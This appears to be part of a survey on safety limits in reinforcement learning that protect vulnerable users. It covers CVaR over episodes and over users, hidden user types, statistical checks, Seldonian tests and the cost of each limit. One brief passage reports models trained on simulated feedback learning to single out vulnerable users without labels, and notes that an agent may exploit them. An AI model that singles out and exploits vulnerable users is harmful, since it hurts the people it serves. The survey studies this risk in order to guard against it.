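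These guarantees apply to groups and put almost no limit on the mean cost to a single person. If a million users had equal numbers of episodes, this CVaR limit would guarantee only that any one user's mean cost is at most 200,000.

The CVaR bound on a group's mean cost also depends on the group's share of episodes, not its share of users. Suppose vulnerable users make up 5% of users but leave after two episodes, while everyone else stays for 20. Vulnerable users then account for 0.5% of episodes, and the bound on their mean cost rises from 4 to about 38. An agent that drives vulnerable people away would therefore weaken the guarantee for those who remain. The operator can avoid this by giving each user the same total weight, however many episodes they have.

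### Protecting groups without labels

Researchers working on fairness in prediction have used the same reasoning to protect groups whose members they can't identify. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that retrains its model on the users who stay. People who get poor predictions are more likely to leave, so the next model has less data from their group and may serve it even worse. In a simulation that began with two equal groups, training on average loss usually made one group's accuracy fall rapidly after about 300 rounds.

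Their remedy minimises the highest mean loss over all reweightings that stay close to the original data. It measures closeness with a chi-squared distance, whereas CVaR caps each example's weight. In practice, the method ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. A designer who knows a lower bound on the size of the smallest group can use the method to put an upper bound on every group's mean loss. In the simulation, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

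Hashimoto and colleagues also collected feedback from 1,000 online workers, who used a text-completion system to copy tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for the other tweets. This feedback from people is useful evidence, but the researchers assigned the dialects and simulated the effects over time from the workers' answers. They advise against using the method for decisions such as loans or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to groups that have suffered historical injustice.

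In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) apply CVaR across groups by calculating each group's mean loss and averaging the worst of these means. If the tail covers everyone, this is the ordinary average, which they associate with John Harsanyi's impartial observer. As the tail shrinks, the average covers fewer groups until only the worst-off group counts, as in John Rawls's maximin principle. The method requires group labels unless each example counts as its own group. In that case, it minimises the average of the highest individual losses, and the bound for unlabelled groups applies.

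However, the highest individual losses may fall outside the most vulnerable group. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) illustrates this with a model that fits one line through the origin to two groups. The majority, 85% of the data, has very noisy outcomes, while the minority's outcomes have no noise but follow the opposite slope. Minimising average loss fits the majority and leaves the minority with a mean error of 1, compared with about 0.8 for the majority. Yet the largest individual errors tend to come from noise in the majority, so training on those errors largely overlooks the minority.

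An agent that limits its worst episodes can also fail to protect vulnerable users. Suppose 95% of users have a 10% chance of a cost of 20 and otherwise no cost, while the other 5% are vulnerable and always have a cost of 8. The vulnerable users' expected cost is four times as high as everyone else's. But ordinary users' unlucky episodes make up 9.5% of all episodes, so they fill the worst 5%, and the CVaR is 20. It would still be 20 even if the agent stopped harming vulnerable users altogether. Helping them lowers the CVaR only after the agent has cut ordinary users' unlucky episodes to below 5% of the total.

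### From prediction to sequential decisions

The group bounds apply unchanged to sequential decisions because they depend only on a list of total costs, and each total can come from one prediction or a hundred actions. But the tail must consist of whole episodes. As earlier examples showed, a tail over single steps can miss harm that builds up in one person, and a tail over future costs from each state can miss differences between users entirely.

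Training guarantees are harder to transfer. If the prediction loss is convex, so is Williamson and Menon's objective, and standard methods can find its minimum. With CVaR over episodes, the strongest guarantee for an ordinary training loop is usually that it reaches a local optimum.

Good theory hasn't always led to better results in prediction either. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods on medical data and found that none consistently beat ordinary training on all the data for the worst-served patient groups. Some groups were small and had few medical events, so the study may have missed real improvements. Still, a valid bound on a group's harm is useful only if training can make the bound low.

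### A tail of users instead of a tail of episodes

Duchi and colleagues avoid confusing noise with disadvantage by averaging over chance before they look for the worst cases. For an agent, this means calculating each user's expected cost and then limiting the mean over the worst share α of users:

CVaRα(Eᵤ[C]) ≤ d.

With α = 10%, this "user CVaR" is 10.5 in the population with lasting vulnerability and 1.95 in the population where harm is random. A limit of 2 therefore rules out intensive mode for everyone in the first population but allows it in the second. If the same limit applied to CVaR over episodes, it would allow intensive mode in only 10.5% of episodes in the second population, and expected return would fall from 10 to 6.42.

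If every user has the same number of episodes, user CVaR can't exceed episode CVaR. The episodes of the worst-off 10% of users then make up 10% of all episodes, and their mean cost is the user CVaR. The worst 10% of all episodes must have a mean cost at least that high, and that mean is the episode CVaR. The two measures are equal if each user's cost is the same in every episode, as in the first population.

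A limit on user CVaR gives groups of users the same guarantees as a limit on episode CVaR, because a group's mean cost is the average of its members' expected costs. The episode limit is stricter, but the extra strictness only protects people against episodes that go badly by chance. Someone who only wants to protect unlabelled groups therefore has little reason to choose the episode limit if they can measure users' expected costs.

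User CVaR also lies between the average limit and the per-user limit. It equals the average when α is 1 and approaches the highest expected cost of any user as α approaches zero. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) argue in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* against considering only the worst case, since some medical treatments can't avoid a fatal outcome. Similarly, a user CVaR limit of 2 with α = 5% can be met even if 1% of patients have an unavoidable expected cost of 3, as long as the next-worst 4% average at most 1.75.

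Greenberg and colleagues developed a training method for the same kind of tail, although they maximise the return of the worst-off cases instead of limiting cost. Their "tasks" can be driving conditions, machines or end users. In terms of users, one round goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of users and run the policy several times with each.
2. Average each user's returns.
3. Select the share α of users with the lowest averages.
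4. Update the policy using all the runs with those users, including the successful ones.

This has a technical advantage over training on the worst episodes. Updating the policy changes how likely the worst episodes are, which can bias training that relies on a critic. Updates don't change how common each kind of user is, so this bias provably disappears if the mix of users is fixed. That assumption would fail if people left after bad treatment, as in Hashimoto's service.

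The basic method discards most of its data, and it failed to learn in the harder simulated control tasks. A second version, which trains more often on difficult tasks, made returns more robust in every experiment. Choosing difficult cases is easy in a simulator, but with real users it would mean experimenting more often on the people the agent serves worst.

### The data that user CVaR needs

To measure user CVaR, an operator needs to know which episodes belong to the same person and to have several episodes for each person, but doesn't need anyone's race, age or diagnosis. With too few episodes per person, the operator can mistake bad luck for lasting vulnerability. The table gives the approximate user CVaR that an operator with very many users would measure for α = 10%.

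| Episodes per user | Lasting vulnerability | Random harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 10.5 | 1.95 |

With one episode per user, the measurement is the same as episode CVaR. Even after 100 episodes per user, the population with random harm appears to exceed a limit of 2 although it doesn't. Duchi and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of people or the number of observations per person, whichever is smaller. More users therefore can't make up for too few episodes per user. The bound also assumes independent observations, but a patient's first course of treatment may affect how the second goes.

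*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows how this problem affects ordinary benchmarks. In one simulated navigation task, CPO's mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. An obstacle layout that was dangerous every time would be the equivalent of a vulnerable user, but identifying one would require repeated tests on the same layout, and each test episode used a new one.

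When people can't repeat an episode, the operator can estimate each person's expected cost from their characteristics. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) train a model to predict loss from chosen attributes, then calculate the CVaR of these predictions, correcting for the model's errors. One of their examples is a system that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The system's errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either alone. To choose α, they suggest using the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which was 5% of the data.

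They also propose reporting the smallest value of α for which the tail's mean loss is acceptable. Every group of at least that size then has an acceptable average result. If a mean cost of 2 is acceptable, the smallest size is 95% in the population with lasting vulnerability, so the guarantee excludes every minority. In the population with random harm, the smallest size is zero because every user's expected cost is below 2.

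The main risk is leaving out the characteristic that makes people vulnerable. The model then averages vulnerable and robust people together and underestimates the tail. Kallus describes the equivalent problem for treatment benefits, where averages over observable groups can make the worst-affected people appear to do better than they do. For costs, user CVaR is at least the CVaR over observable types and at most the CVaR over episodes. In the first population, an operator with one episode per user and no informative characteristics would know only that user CVaR was between 1.95 and 10.5.

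### Should random and predictable harm count alike?

The best argument for limiting the worst episodes is that a severe injury is just as bad for someone who was unlucky as for someone who was always going to suffer it. In both populations, 5% of people have a cost of 20 after one episode. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) judge automated decisions from the position of someone who doesn't know which person they will be. To someone in that position, a 5% chance of being vulnerable is no better or worse than a 5% chance of being unlucky.

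Harm may also seem random only because of what doctors don't yet know. If a new blood test revealed which 5% of patients react badly to a drug, their harm would become predictable, but the same people would have the same reactions. It seems strange that a policy could break a safety limit just because of the test.

People who want to treat the two cases differently can reply that the test changes what the operator can do. Before the test, the operator can prevent the harm only by giving everyone mild mode. Afterwards, the operator can give it to the vulnerable patients alone, which reduces return far less, so continuing to harm them would be much harder to justify.

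They can also argue that everyone in the second population bears a risk in return for their own benefit, whereas vulnerable users in the first are certain to suffer. Over 20 episodes, even someone behind the veil of ignorance has a reason to care about the difference, because a cautious person would rather face a total cost that will probably be below 60 than a 5% chance of a total of 400.

This reply is convincing for harms from which people recover, such as a week of side effects, but not for irreversible harm. If a cost of 20 meant death, 5% of the first population would die within 20 episodes, compared with 64% of the second. Averaging over a user's future episodes makes little sense if the user may not survive the first one, so an operator should limit the probability of irreversible harm directly, even when everyone faces the same risk.

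For less extreme harms, a designer can count bad luck but give it less weight than lasting vulnerability. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) calculates a risk score for each component of a classifier's errors and then applies a second risk measure across the scores. An agent's designer could similarly score each user by averaging their expected cost and the mean cost of their worst 10% of episodes. The worst 10% of users would then have a mean score of 10.5 if vulnerability is lasting and 6.2 if harm is random.

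## Can vulnerable users be recognised, and their limits checked?

A per-user limit protects vulnerable people only if the agent can tell them apart from everyone else. An agent that knows nothing about its users can apply only the average limit.

A rough description of users gives only partial protection. Suppose the agent in the two-user example asks a screening question, and 80% of vulnerable users and 10% of robust users answer yes. About 30% of those who answer yes are vulnerable, so intensive mode has a mean cost of 6.6 in that group. A limit of 2 on each group's expected cost therefore allows intensive mode in only 30% of the group's episodes, but each vulnerable person in the group still has an expected cost of 6, three times the limit. Vulnerable people who answer no fare worse. They make up about 1% of their group, so intensive mode has a mean cost of only 1.2 there, which is below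 the limit. They therefore get intensive mode every time and incur a cost of 20.

### Learning a user's type from behaviour

An agent that can't observe a user's type may be able to infer it from how the user responds. Hallak and colleagues, who model the type as a hidden context, propose a method with four stages:

1. Sort past episodes into a small number of types, according to how users responded.
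2. With each new user, follow an exploratory policy for a while.
3. Match the user's responses to one of the types.
4. Use the best policy for that type for the rest of the episode.

The agent starts every episode without knowing the user's type, so it always loses something before it can identify the user. No matter how well it has learned what the types are like, its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, compared with an agent that knew each user's type from the start. This may be tolerable for a website that loses a few clicks, but when the loss is harm, every vulnerable newcomer is unprotected until the agent recognises them. The method also assumes that past data contain enough episodes of each type. A rare type may not form its own group, and very short episodes may contain too little information to classify anyone.

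A designer can protect users in the early episodes by making exploration safe for every type of user. With a limit of 2, the agent may give an unrecognised user intensive mode in 10% of episodes, because even a vulnerable user then has an expected cost of 2. The first intensive episode reveals the user's type, but it is on average the tenth episode, and many users will leave before then.

In the example, mild mode can't help identify vulnerable users because its cost is zero for everyone. If it instead gave 30% of vulnerable users and 10% of robust users a headache, one headache would raise the probability that a user is vulnerable from 5% to only 14%. Raising it to 95% would take roughly 38 mild episodes with a typical vulnerable user.

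*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) formalises this kind of caution. The agent follows a policy already known to be safe until its estimates are precise enough to permit a better one. With high probability, every policy it uses meets the limit, and the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only logarithmically. However, the agent learns about one process that stays the same across episodes. If each new user were a different process, the agent would have to repeat much of its time on the safe policy for each user.

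An agent that can infer which users are vulnerable may protect or exploit them, depending on its reward and limits. Hallak and colleagues motivate their work with a website that infers a visitor's age, gender or income from the pages they visit, and uses this to choose both relevant content and profitable advertisements. In the study of models trained on simulated user feedback, the models learned to single out the 2% of users who were vulnerable, without any label identifying them.

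### Robust treatment for patients who differ

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the hidden-context model to prostate cancer. The drug abiraterone suppresses drug-sensitive cancer cells, but continuous treatment leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors therefore paused the drug when PSA, a blood marker, fell to half its original level and resumed it when PSA recovered. This rule was the same for every patient and used only the latest measurement.

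In their model, the context is the patient's initial mix of sensitive and resistant cells, how strongly the cells compete, and how fast they grow. The agent never observes these quantities and chooses each month's treatment from the history of PSA measurements and earlier decisions. In a simulator fitted to the records of 32 patients, the mean time before the cancer progressed was 50.4 months under the learned policy and 29.6 months under the pilot rule, with treatment in a similar share of months.

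With random PSA errors of up to about 20%, the original policy lost much of its advantage, and the pilot rule did barely better than continuous treatment. Training with such errors restored most of the benefit. Xie and colleagues also trained a policy against an adversary that could change how the simulated patients' tumours behaved. This policy did nearly as well as the original in the unchanged simulator and substantially better when the tumours behaved differently.

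These results show that an agent can adapt to patients without first assigning them to labelled types. But the basic objective is average reward over patients, with no separate limit on harm. A mean of 50 months doesn't show whether some kinds of patient do worse than they would under the pilot rule. The robust version protects against errors in the disease model, but it isn't designed to guarantee each patient a minimum result.

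### How many people a check needs

Even if the operator can recognise a vulnerable group, it needs enough members to check that the limit holds. Suppose the true rate of serious harm in the group is p. The probability of seeing no serious harm among n independent members is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If none of the n members suffers serious harm, the rate of serious harm is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 members.

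A sample of 300 is the minimum, and it will reject many policies that are in fact safe enough:

| True rate of serious harm | Chance that none of 300 members suffers it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A policy that causes serious harm at half the permitted rate would fail this check more than three times out of four. The operator can still certify the 1% limit if one member suffers serious harm, but it needs a sample of about 470 members, or about 630 if two do. If the operator checks 100 groups, it needs about 760 unharmed members in each to keep the chance of wrongly passing any group below 5%.

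If the group makes up 0.15% of users and the operator can't pick out its members in advance, the operator needs to sample about 200,000 users to find 300 of them. To be 95% sure of finding at least 300, the operator needs to sample about 220,000.

Tail episodes are scarce when checking the worst cases, just as they are in training. With α = 10%, a CVaR estimate from 100 episodes averages only the ten highest costs. When everyone in the two-user example gets intensive mode, the true CVaR is 10.5, but about 90% of estimates from 100 episodes fall between 4.8 and 16.2. With 10,000 episodes, the estimate averages 1,000 costs and the range narrows to about 9.8 to 11.2.

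No sample size solves the earlier problem of measuring individual harm relative to a baseline.

### The 0.15% of ChatGPT users

A group of 0.15% is a realistic size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap among the three groups. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

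Someone may be suicidal one week and not the next, so the weekly figure doesn't describe a fixed group of users, and the share over a year is probably higher. The weekly figure also leaves out people who give no explicit sign.

Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts the number of such users at more than a million a week, out of over 800 million. OpenAI could therefore easily find 300 of them. A counselling service with 10,000 users and the same share would have only 15. Even if none of the 15 suffered serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the group's rate of serious harm would be 18%.

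The operator needs a classifier to find members of the group, and classifiers raise many false alarms when a condition is rare. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it flags 135 of the 150 members and about 1,000 other people. Only 12% of the flagged users belong to the group, so the operator must review about 2,500 flagged users to find 300 members.

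The 15 missed members are a more serious problem. If the policy seriously harmed all of them and none of the other 135, the rate of serious harm for the whole group would be 10%, but a check of the flagged members would find none. This is plausible, because people who express distress indirectly may be both harder to detect and more likely to get a harmful reply. A better check would also review a random sample of unflagged users, but that would again require a very large sample.

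Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as harm. In OpenAI's evaluations, mental health clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement may be higher for the most serious harms, but certifying a 1% harm rate is of little use if reviewers disagree about far more than 1% of cases.

OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. On more than 1,000 of these about self-harm and suicide, automated graders rated the updated model as 91% compliant with its guidelines, up from 77%. The test is useful for comparing models, but OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the remaining 9% doesn't estimate the group's risk.

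### Safety tests that can return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the check into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm a, trained on data D, must then satisfy

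Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here is over random data sets. With δ = 5%, the algorithm may return an unacceptable policy for at most one data set in 20. In a chance constraint, δ instead caps the share of episodes that exceed the limit.

A typical algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
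3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The option to return no solution matters most for small groups, because an ordinary algorithm returns a policy however little data it has. When a Seldonian algorithm finds no solution, the operator can keep the existing policy, but this protects people only if that policy is safe.

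Thomas and colleagues tested this on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated insulin doses before meals, and each day was one episode. The algorithm could change the policy only if the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, it never made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar still often made it worse.

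This is probably the best answer to the hidden-type problem for long-term users. If all the data come from one person, the test protects that person even if their type is unknown. The initial treatment, if acceptable, protects them during the early episodes. But the limit is on average harm across that person's days, and someone who uses a system only once or twice would never provide enough data for the test.

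The choice of statistical test matters when harm is rare. Thomas and colleagues allow Student's t-test, which adds a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to its mean. They call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. If 100 members of a group show no harm, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the harm rate, while the 3/n rule gives 3%. Hoeffding's inequality, which they also use, avoids this error but needs about 15,000 unharmed members to certify a harm rate of at most 1%, compared with 300 for the exact calculation.

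### Later versions of the safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the safety test to language models. As in *Safe RLHF*, they maximise helpfulness under a limit on mean harmfulness, which a separate model scores, but make the limit pessimistic. If the trained language model fails a test on held-out prompts, the method returns no solution. In experiments with three small language models, they report that the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

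However, the test limits only the mean harmfulness score, so safe replies can still offset harmful ones. The guarantee also covers only the harmfulness model's scores, which may underestimate harm to unusual users. An operator could run a separate test on prompts from a vulnerable group, but Chittepu and colleagues use the t-test by default, which would be unreliable for rare harms.

Repeated attempts can also undermine a safety test. Suppose an operator trains 20 unsafe candidates and tests each on fresh data, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

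Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address a related bias, which arises when an operator estimates the risk of many policies and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe. Their method starts with a known safe policy and an untested new one, and caps how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. The cap starts strict, and the method loosens it only while the risk estimated from the safe policy's data, plus a margin for error, stays within the limit. The resulting policy lies between the two, so the operator gets some improvement where a pass-or-fail test might yield none.

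Prinster and colleagues proved guarantees for finite samples and tested the method on medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, among other tasks. The method again limits expected loss over the whole mix of cases.

*SMC-ES* (2026) gives a guarantee closer to a chance constraint. With confidence 1 − δ, the returned policy violates safety or falls short of a stated reward in at most a share ε of scenarios. If ε is 1%, the policy could still violate safety every time for a group that makes up 0.15% of scenarios. Guaranteeing that group a violation rate of at most 1% would require an ε of 0.0015%. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 200,000 scenarios without a violation, which is also how many random samples it would take to find about 300 members of the group. An operator that can recognise the group can test 300 members directly, which is a strong practical reason to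 be able to recognise them.

### Limits learned from pooled preferences

An operator might try to learn a shared limit from users' preferences instead of classifying the users. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study users who want different things but all dislike unsafe behaviour. Their method infers a hidden variable for each user from a set of their choices, and learns a "skill", or way of behaving, for each value of that variable. A second policy then combines these skills to perform new tasks. Since every skill reflects the shared dislike of unsafe behaviour, the combination should be safe.

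In six simulated robot environments, the two versions of the method incurred 2% or 3% of the safety costs of an agent that pursued only the task. They earned about 92% as much reward as a method that was given the true safety costs. The computer-generated users were designed to share one safety rule, so the experiments don't test what happens when people disagree about risk.

In an appendix, Lin and Brown consider users who accept different amounts of total cost. They define the consensus as the most permissive threshold, because everyone dislikes outcomes that exceed it. If 99 users accept a cost of at most 2 and one accepts 20, the consensus is 20, so a single tolerant user removes the protection that everyone else wanted. Using the strictest threshold instead would let a single cautious user restrict everyone, so respecting people's actual preferences again requires separate limits.

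An agent that combines skills can exceed even the permissive limit. Lin and Brown give a two-step example with a limit of 1. One skill has a cost of 1 only at the first step, and the other has a cost of 1 only at the second. Each skill meets the limit, but an agent that uses the first skill and then switches to the second has a total cost of 2. Keeping to one skill for a whole episode prevents this but makes the agent less flexible.

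When one kind of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the more common approach of fitting a single reward model to everyone's choices favoured that kind of user's goals. Averaged over several weights on the model's reward, the agents' task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 (where 1 is the reward of the method that was given the safety costs), and their safety cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. The results of Lin and Brown's method barely changed. But it was much less safe when each set contained fewer choices by the same user, even with the same total amount of data. With so little information about each user, its model sometimes learned to prefer the less unsafe of two unsafe options.

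Preferences are also a poor guide to vulnerability. They show how much risk people accept, which may have little to do with how badly they would suffer. In the simulated-feedback study, the users who gave harmful replies high ratings were the most vulnerable.

### Objections to labelling users as vulnerable

Critics can object that an operator will label many people wrongly. With the classifier described above, about seven people outside the group would get gentler treatment for each member who got it. How much this matters depends on what the wrongly labelled people lose. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI says apply safety guidelines more consistently. A wrongly flagged user might only get a slower answer. Withholding an effective drug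 from seven patients to protect one would be much harder to defend.

An operator can reduce these errors by treating the first flag as a reason to look more closely. Out of 100,000 users, a second, independent check of equal accuracy would leave about 122 members and only 10 other people flagged. But it would also raise the number of missed members from 15 to about 28, and two checks of the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more members but also cause more false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes failures to block harmful content mostly to a classifier that underestimated its severity.

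The privacy objection is harder to answer. A record that someone may be suicidal or easily manipulated could seriously harm that person if it leaked or reached an employer, insurer or advertiser. People who fear being labelled may also stop mentioning their problems, which would make them harder to protect.

Recognising vulnerable users more reliably tends to require more surveillance. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. The company has also been researching safeguards that work across separate conversations. An agent that forgets each conversation is more private but may miss patterns that appear only over several conversations.

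Operators can limit the harm from labelling users as vulnerable by keeping labels for a short time, letting users see and correct them, and storing only the resulting restriction, such as a maximum dose. They can also keep labels away from any system that selects advertisements or maximises engagement. A restriction can still reveal why a user has it, and users must trust the operator to follow its own rules.

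Refusing to label people for privacy reasons doesn't stop an agent from inferring who is vulnerable. If exploiting them increases its reward, it may learn to do so, and an operator without labels will find the harm much harder to detect. This justifies labels for protection and auditing, but not for every purpose. For people with a long history of use, a safety test needs no label, because it only has to establish from each person's own record that a change of treatment is unlikely to harm them.

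## How much performance does each kind of limit cost?

A limit that protects each user can't raise the best achievable return, because it only rules out policies that an average limit would allow. In the example of robust and vulnerable users, it reduces the best achievable return by about 2% if the agent can recognise vulnerable users and by up to 40% if it can't. Losses in experiments are harder to interpret, since agents often achieve lower returns than their limits allow because training went badly.

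### Why an average limit never earns less

Suppose the agent can see each user's type, and let Vᵤ(b) be the best expected return from a user of type u whose expected cost may be at most b. Under a per-user limit of d, the agent earns Vᵤ(d) from each type. But if every type's expected cost is at most d, so is the mean. The average limit therefore allows the same policy, and perhaps better ones:

best return under an average limit of d ≥ Σ ρ(u) · Vᵤ(d), summing over all types u.

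Tercan and Ozay derive this inequality from the linear program. They take the best visit counts for each starting state, weight them by that state's share of episodes and add them. The sum satisfies the average limit and describes a possible policy for the mixed population. They use the inequality to get a lower bound on the best return under a new mix, although computing the bound requires solving a separate problem for every starting state.

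Protection lowers the return because it stops the agent from transferring unused budget between types of user, which an average limit allows. With a budget of 2, each robust user in intensive mode leaves 1 unit unused. There are 19 robust users for every vulnerable one, so under an average limit a vulnerable user can have an expected cost of up to 2 + 19 = 21, enough for intensive mode every time. This raises the return from a vulnerable user from 6.4 to 10. Vulnerable users are 5% of all users, so the average return rises by 0.05 × 3.6 = 0.18, from 9.82 to 10.

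The Lagrange multipliers give an upper bound on this price. Let bᵤ be type u's expected cost under the best policy for the average limit, and λᵤ its multiplier under the per-user limit. Because Vᵤ is concave, the price is at most

Σ ρ(u) · λᵤ · (bᵤ − d).

Robust users have a multiplier of zero, so the bound on lost return in the example is 0.05 × 0.2 × (20 − 2) = 0.18, which equals the actual loss. In the reversed example, where intensive mode adds 100 to the return from a vulnerable user, the multiplier is 5 and the loss is 4.5. Protection therefore reduces return only slightly when the protected group is small or gains little per unit of harm.

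Part of the lost return comes simply from reducing total harm. The per-user limit lowers the mean cost from 1.95 to 1.05, and an average limit of 1.05 would give the same return, 9.82. Protecting each user therefore loses no further return in the original example. In the reversed example, the same cut in total harm accounts for 3.6 of the 4.5 in lost return, and the other 0.9 is due to how the per-user limit distributes the harm.

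By the same reasoning, at the same budget, the best policy under a realised-cost limit can't earn more reward than the best policy under a per-user limit, and the best policy under a CVaR limit can't earn more than the best policy under an average limit. A chance limit has no fixed place in this order because it can allow policies that an average limit forbids.

### The price when the agent can't tell users apart

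If types are hidden, the agent has to give everyone intensive mode with the same probability p. The expected return is then 6 + 4p, and each limit determines how large p can be.

| Limit | Chance that a vulnerable user gets intensive mode | Expected return if types are visible | Expected return if types are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of at most 2 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Serious harm in at most 1% of episodes | 20% | 9.84 | 6.8 |
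| Mean cost of at most 2 in the worst 10% of episodes | 10.5% | 9.82 | 6.42 |
| Expected cost of at most 2 to each user | 10% | 9.82 | 6.4 |
| Cost of at most 2 in every episode | 0% | 9.80 | 6 |

Vulnerable users get the same treatment whether or not the agent can recognise them, so the second column applies to both cases. The difference in return comes entirely from robust users, who lose a treatment that would have done them little harm. When types are hidden, the per-user limit lowers return by 3.6 in total. Treating vulnerable users more gently accounts for 0.18 of this, and not knowing who they are accounts for the other 3.42, or 95%.

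When user types are hidden, the kind of limit affects the return much less than the level of protection does. Any limit that lowers a vulnerable user's expected cost to 2 must restrict intensive mode to 10% of episodes, so the return is 6.4 under an average, chance, CVaR or per-user limit. To give vulnerable users the same protection while losing less return, the operator needs better information about them.

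Even imperfect information about who is vulnerable raises the return. In the previous section's example, 80% of vulnerable users and 10% of robust users answer yes to the screening question. The agent can withhold intensive mode from everyone who answers yes and give it to the others half the time. A vulnerable user's expected cost is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2, and the expected return rises from 6.4 to 7.73. With a classifier that flags 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of robust users, the agent can give intensive mode to everyone who isn't flagged, which raises the return to 9.78.

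These figures assume that the classifier misses vulnerable users at random. If it misses the same people every time, their expected cost is 20, and the policy breaks the per-user limit for them.

An agent can also learn the types of users who return. Under the cautious exploration described earlier, it gives users of unknown type intensive mode 10% of the time until the first intensive episode reveals their type. After that, robust users always get intensive mode, and vulnerable users still get it 10% of the time. The average return per episode over 20 episodes is 8.32. If the limit is instead a total cost of 40 per user over the 20 episodes, the agent can give everyone intensive mode in the first episode, then continue it for robust users and use it once more for vulnerable users. The average return per episode is then 9.82, the same as if types had been visible from the start, but only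 because every vulnerable user incurs a cost of 20 in the first episode.

### Tail limits on simulated robots

In experiments, nobody knows the best return under each limit, so researchers can only compare the policies that training finds. Tetteh and Fleming made the most direct comparison in their October 2026 study, the source of the earlier example of a robot that met its average limit but had very high-cost episodes. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard suite of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. They call a policy tail-safe if the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 test episodes have a mean cost of at most 25.

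They first tested five algorithms that limit average cost: CPO, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian. FOCOPS is a relative of CPO with simpler updates, and the three Lagrangian methods apply the same idea to different learning algorithms. In the three navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons without running into hazards. None of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task was tail-safe. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

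Despite the title of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, eight of its nine combinations exceeded the average cost limit, with mean costs between 47 and 87. These results mostly show that the algorithms failed to enforce an average limit, not that meeting one leaves a severe tail. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, but its return was only 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25 on that task, at roughly twice the permitted mean cost.

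Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of training, in 38 runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- A critic predicts where the robot can still avoid a violation. The agent pursues reward in those states and tries to reduce the danger elsewhere.
- The agent sees its remaining budget and loses its reward once the budget runs out, as in Sauté RL.
- The Lagrange multiplier responds to the tail of recent episodes instead of their mean.
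- A critic predicts the distribution of future costs, and the agent avoids actions with a high predicted tail.

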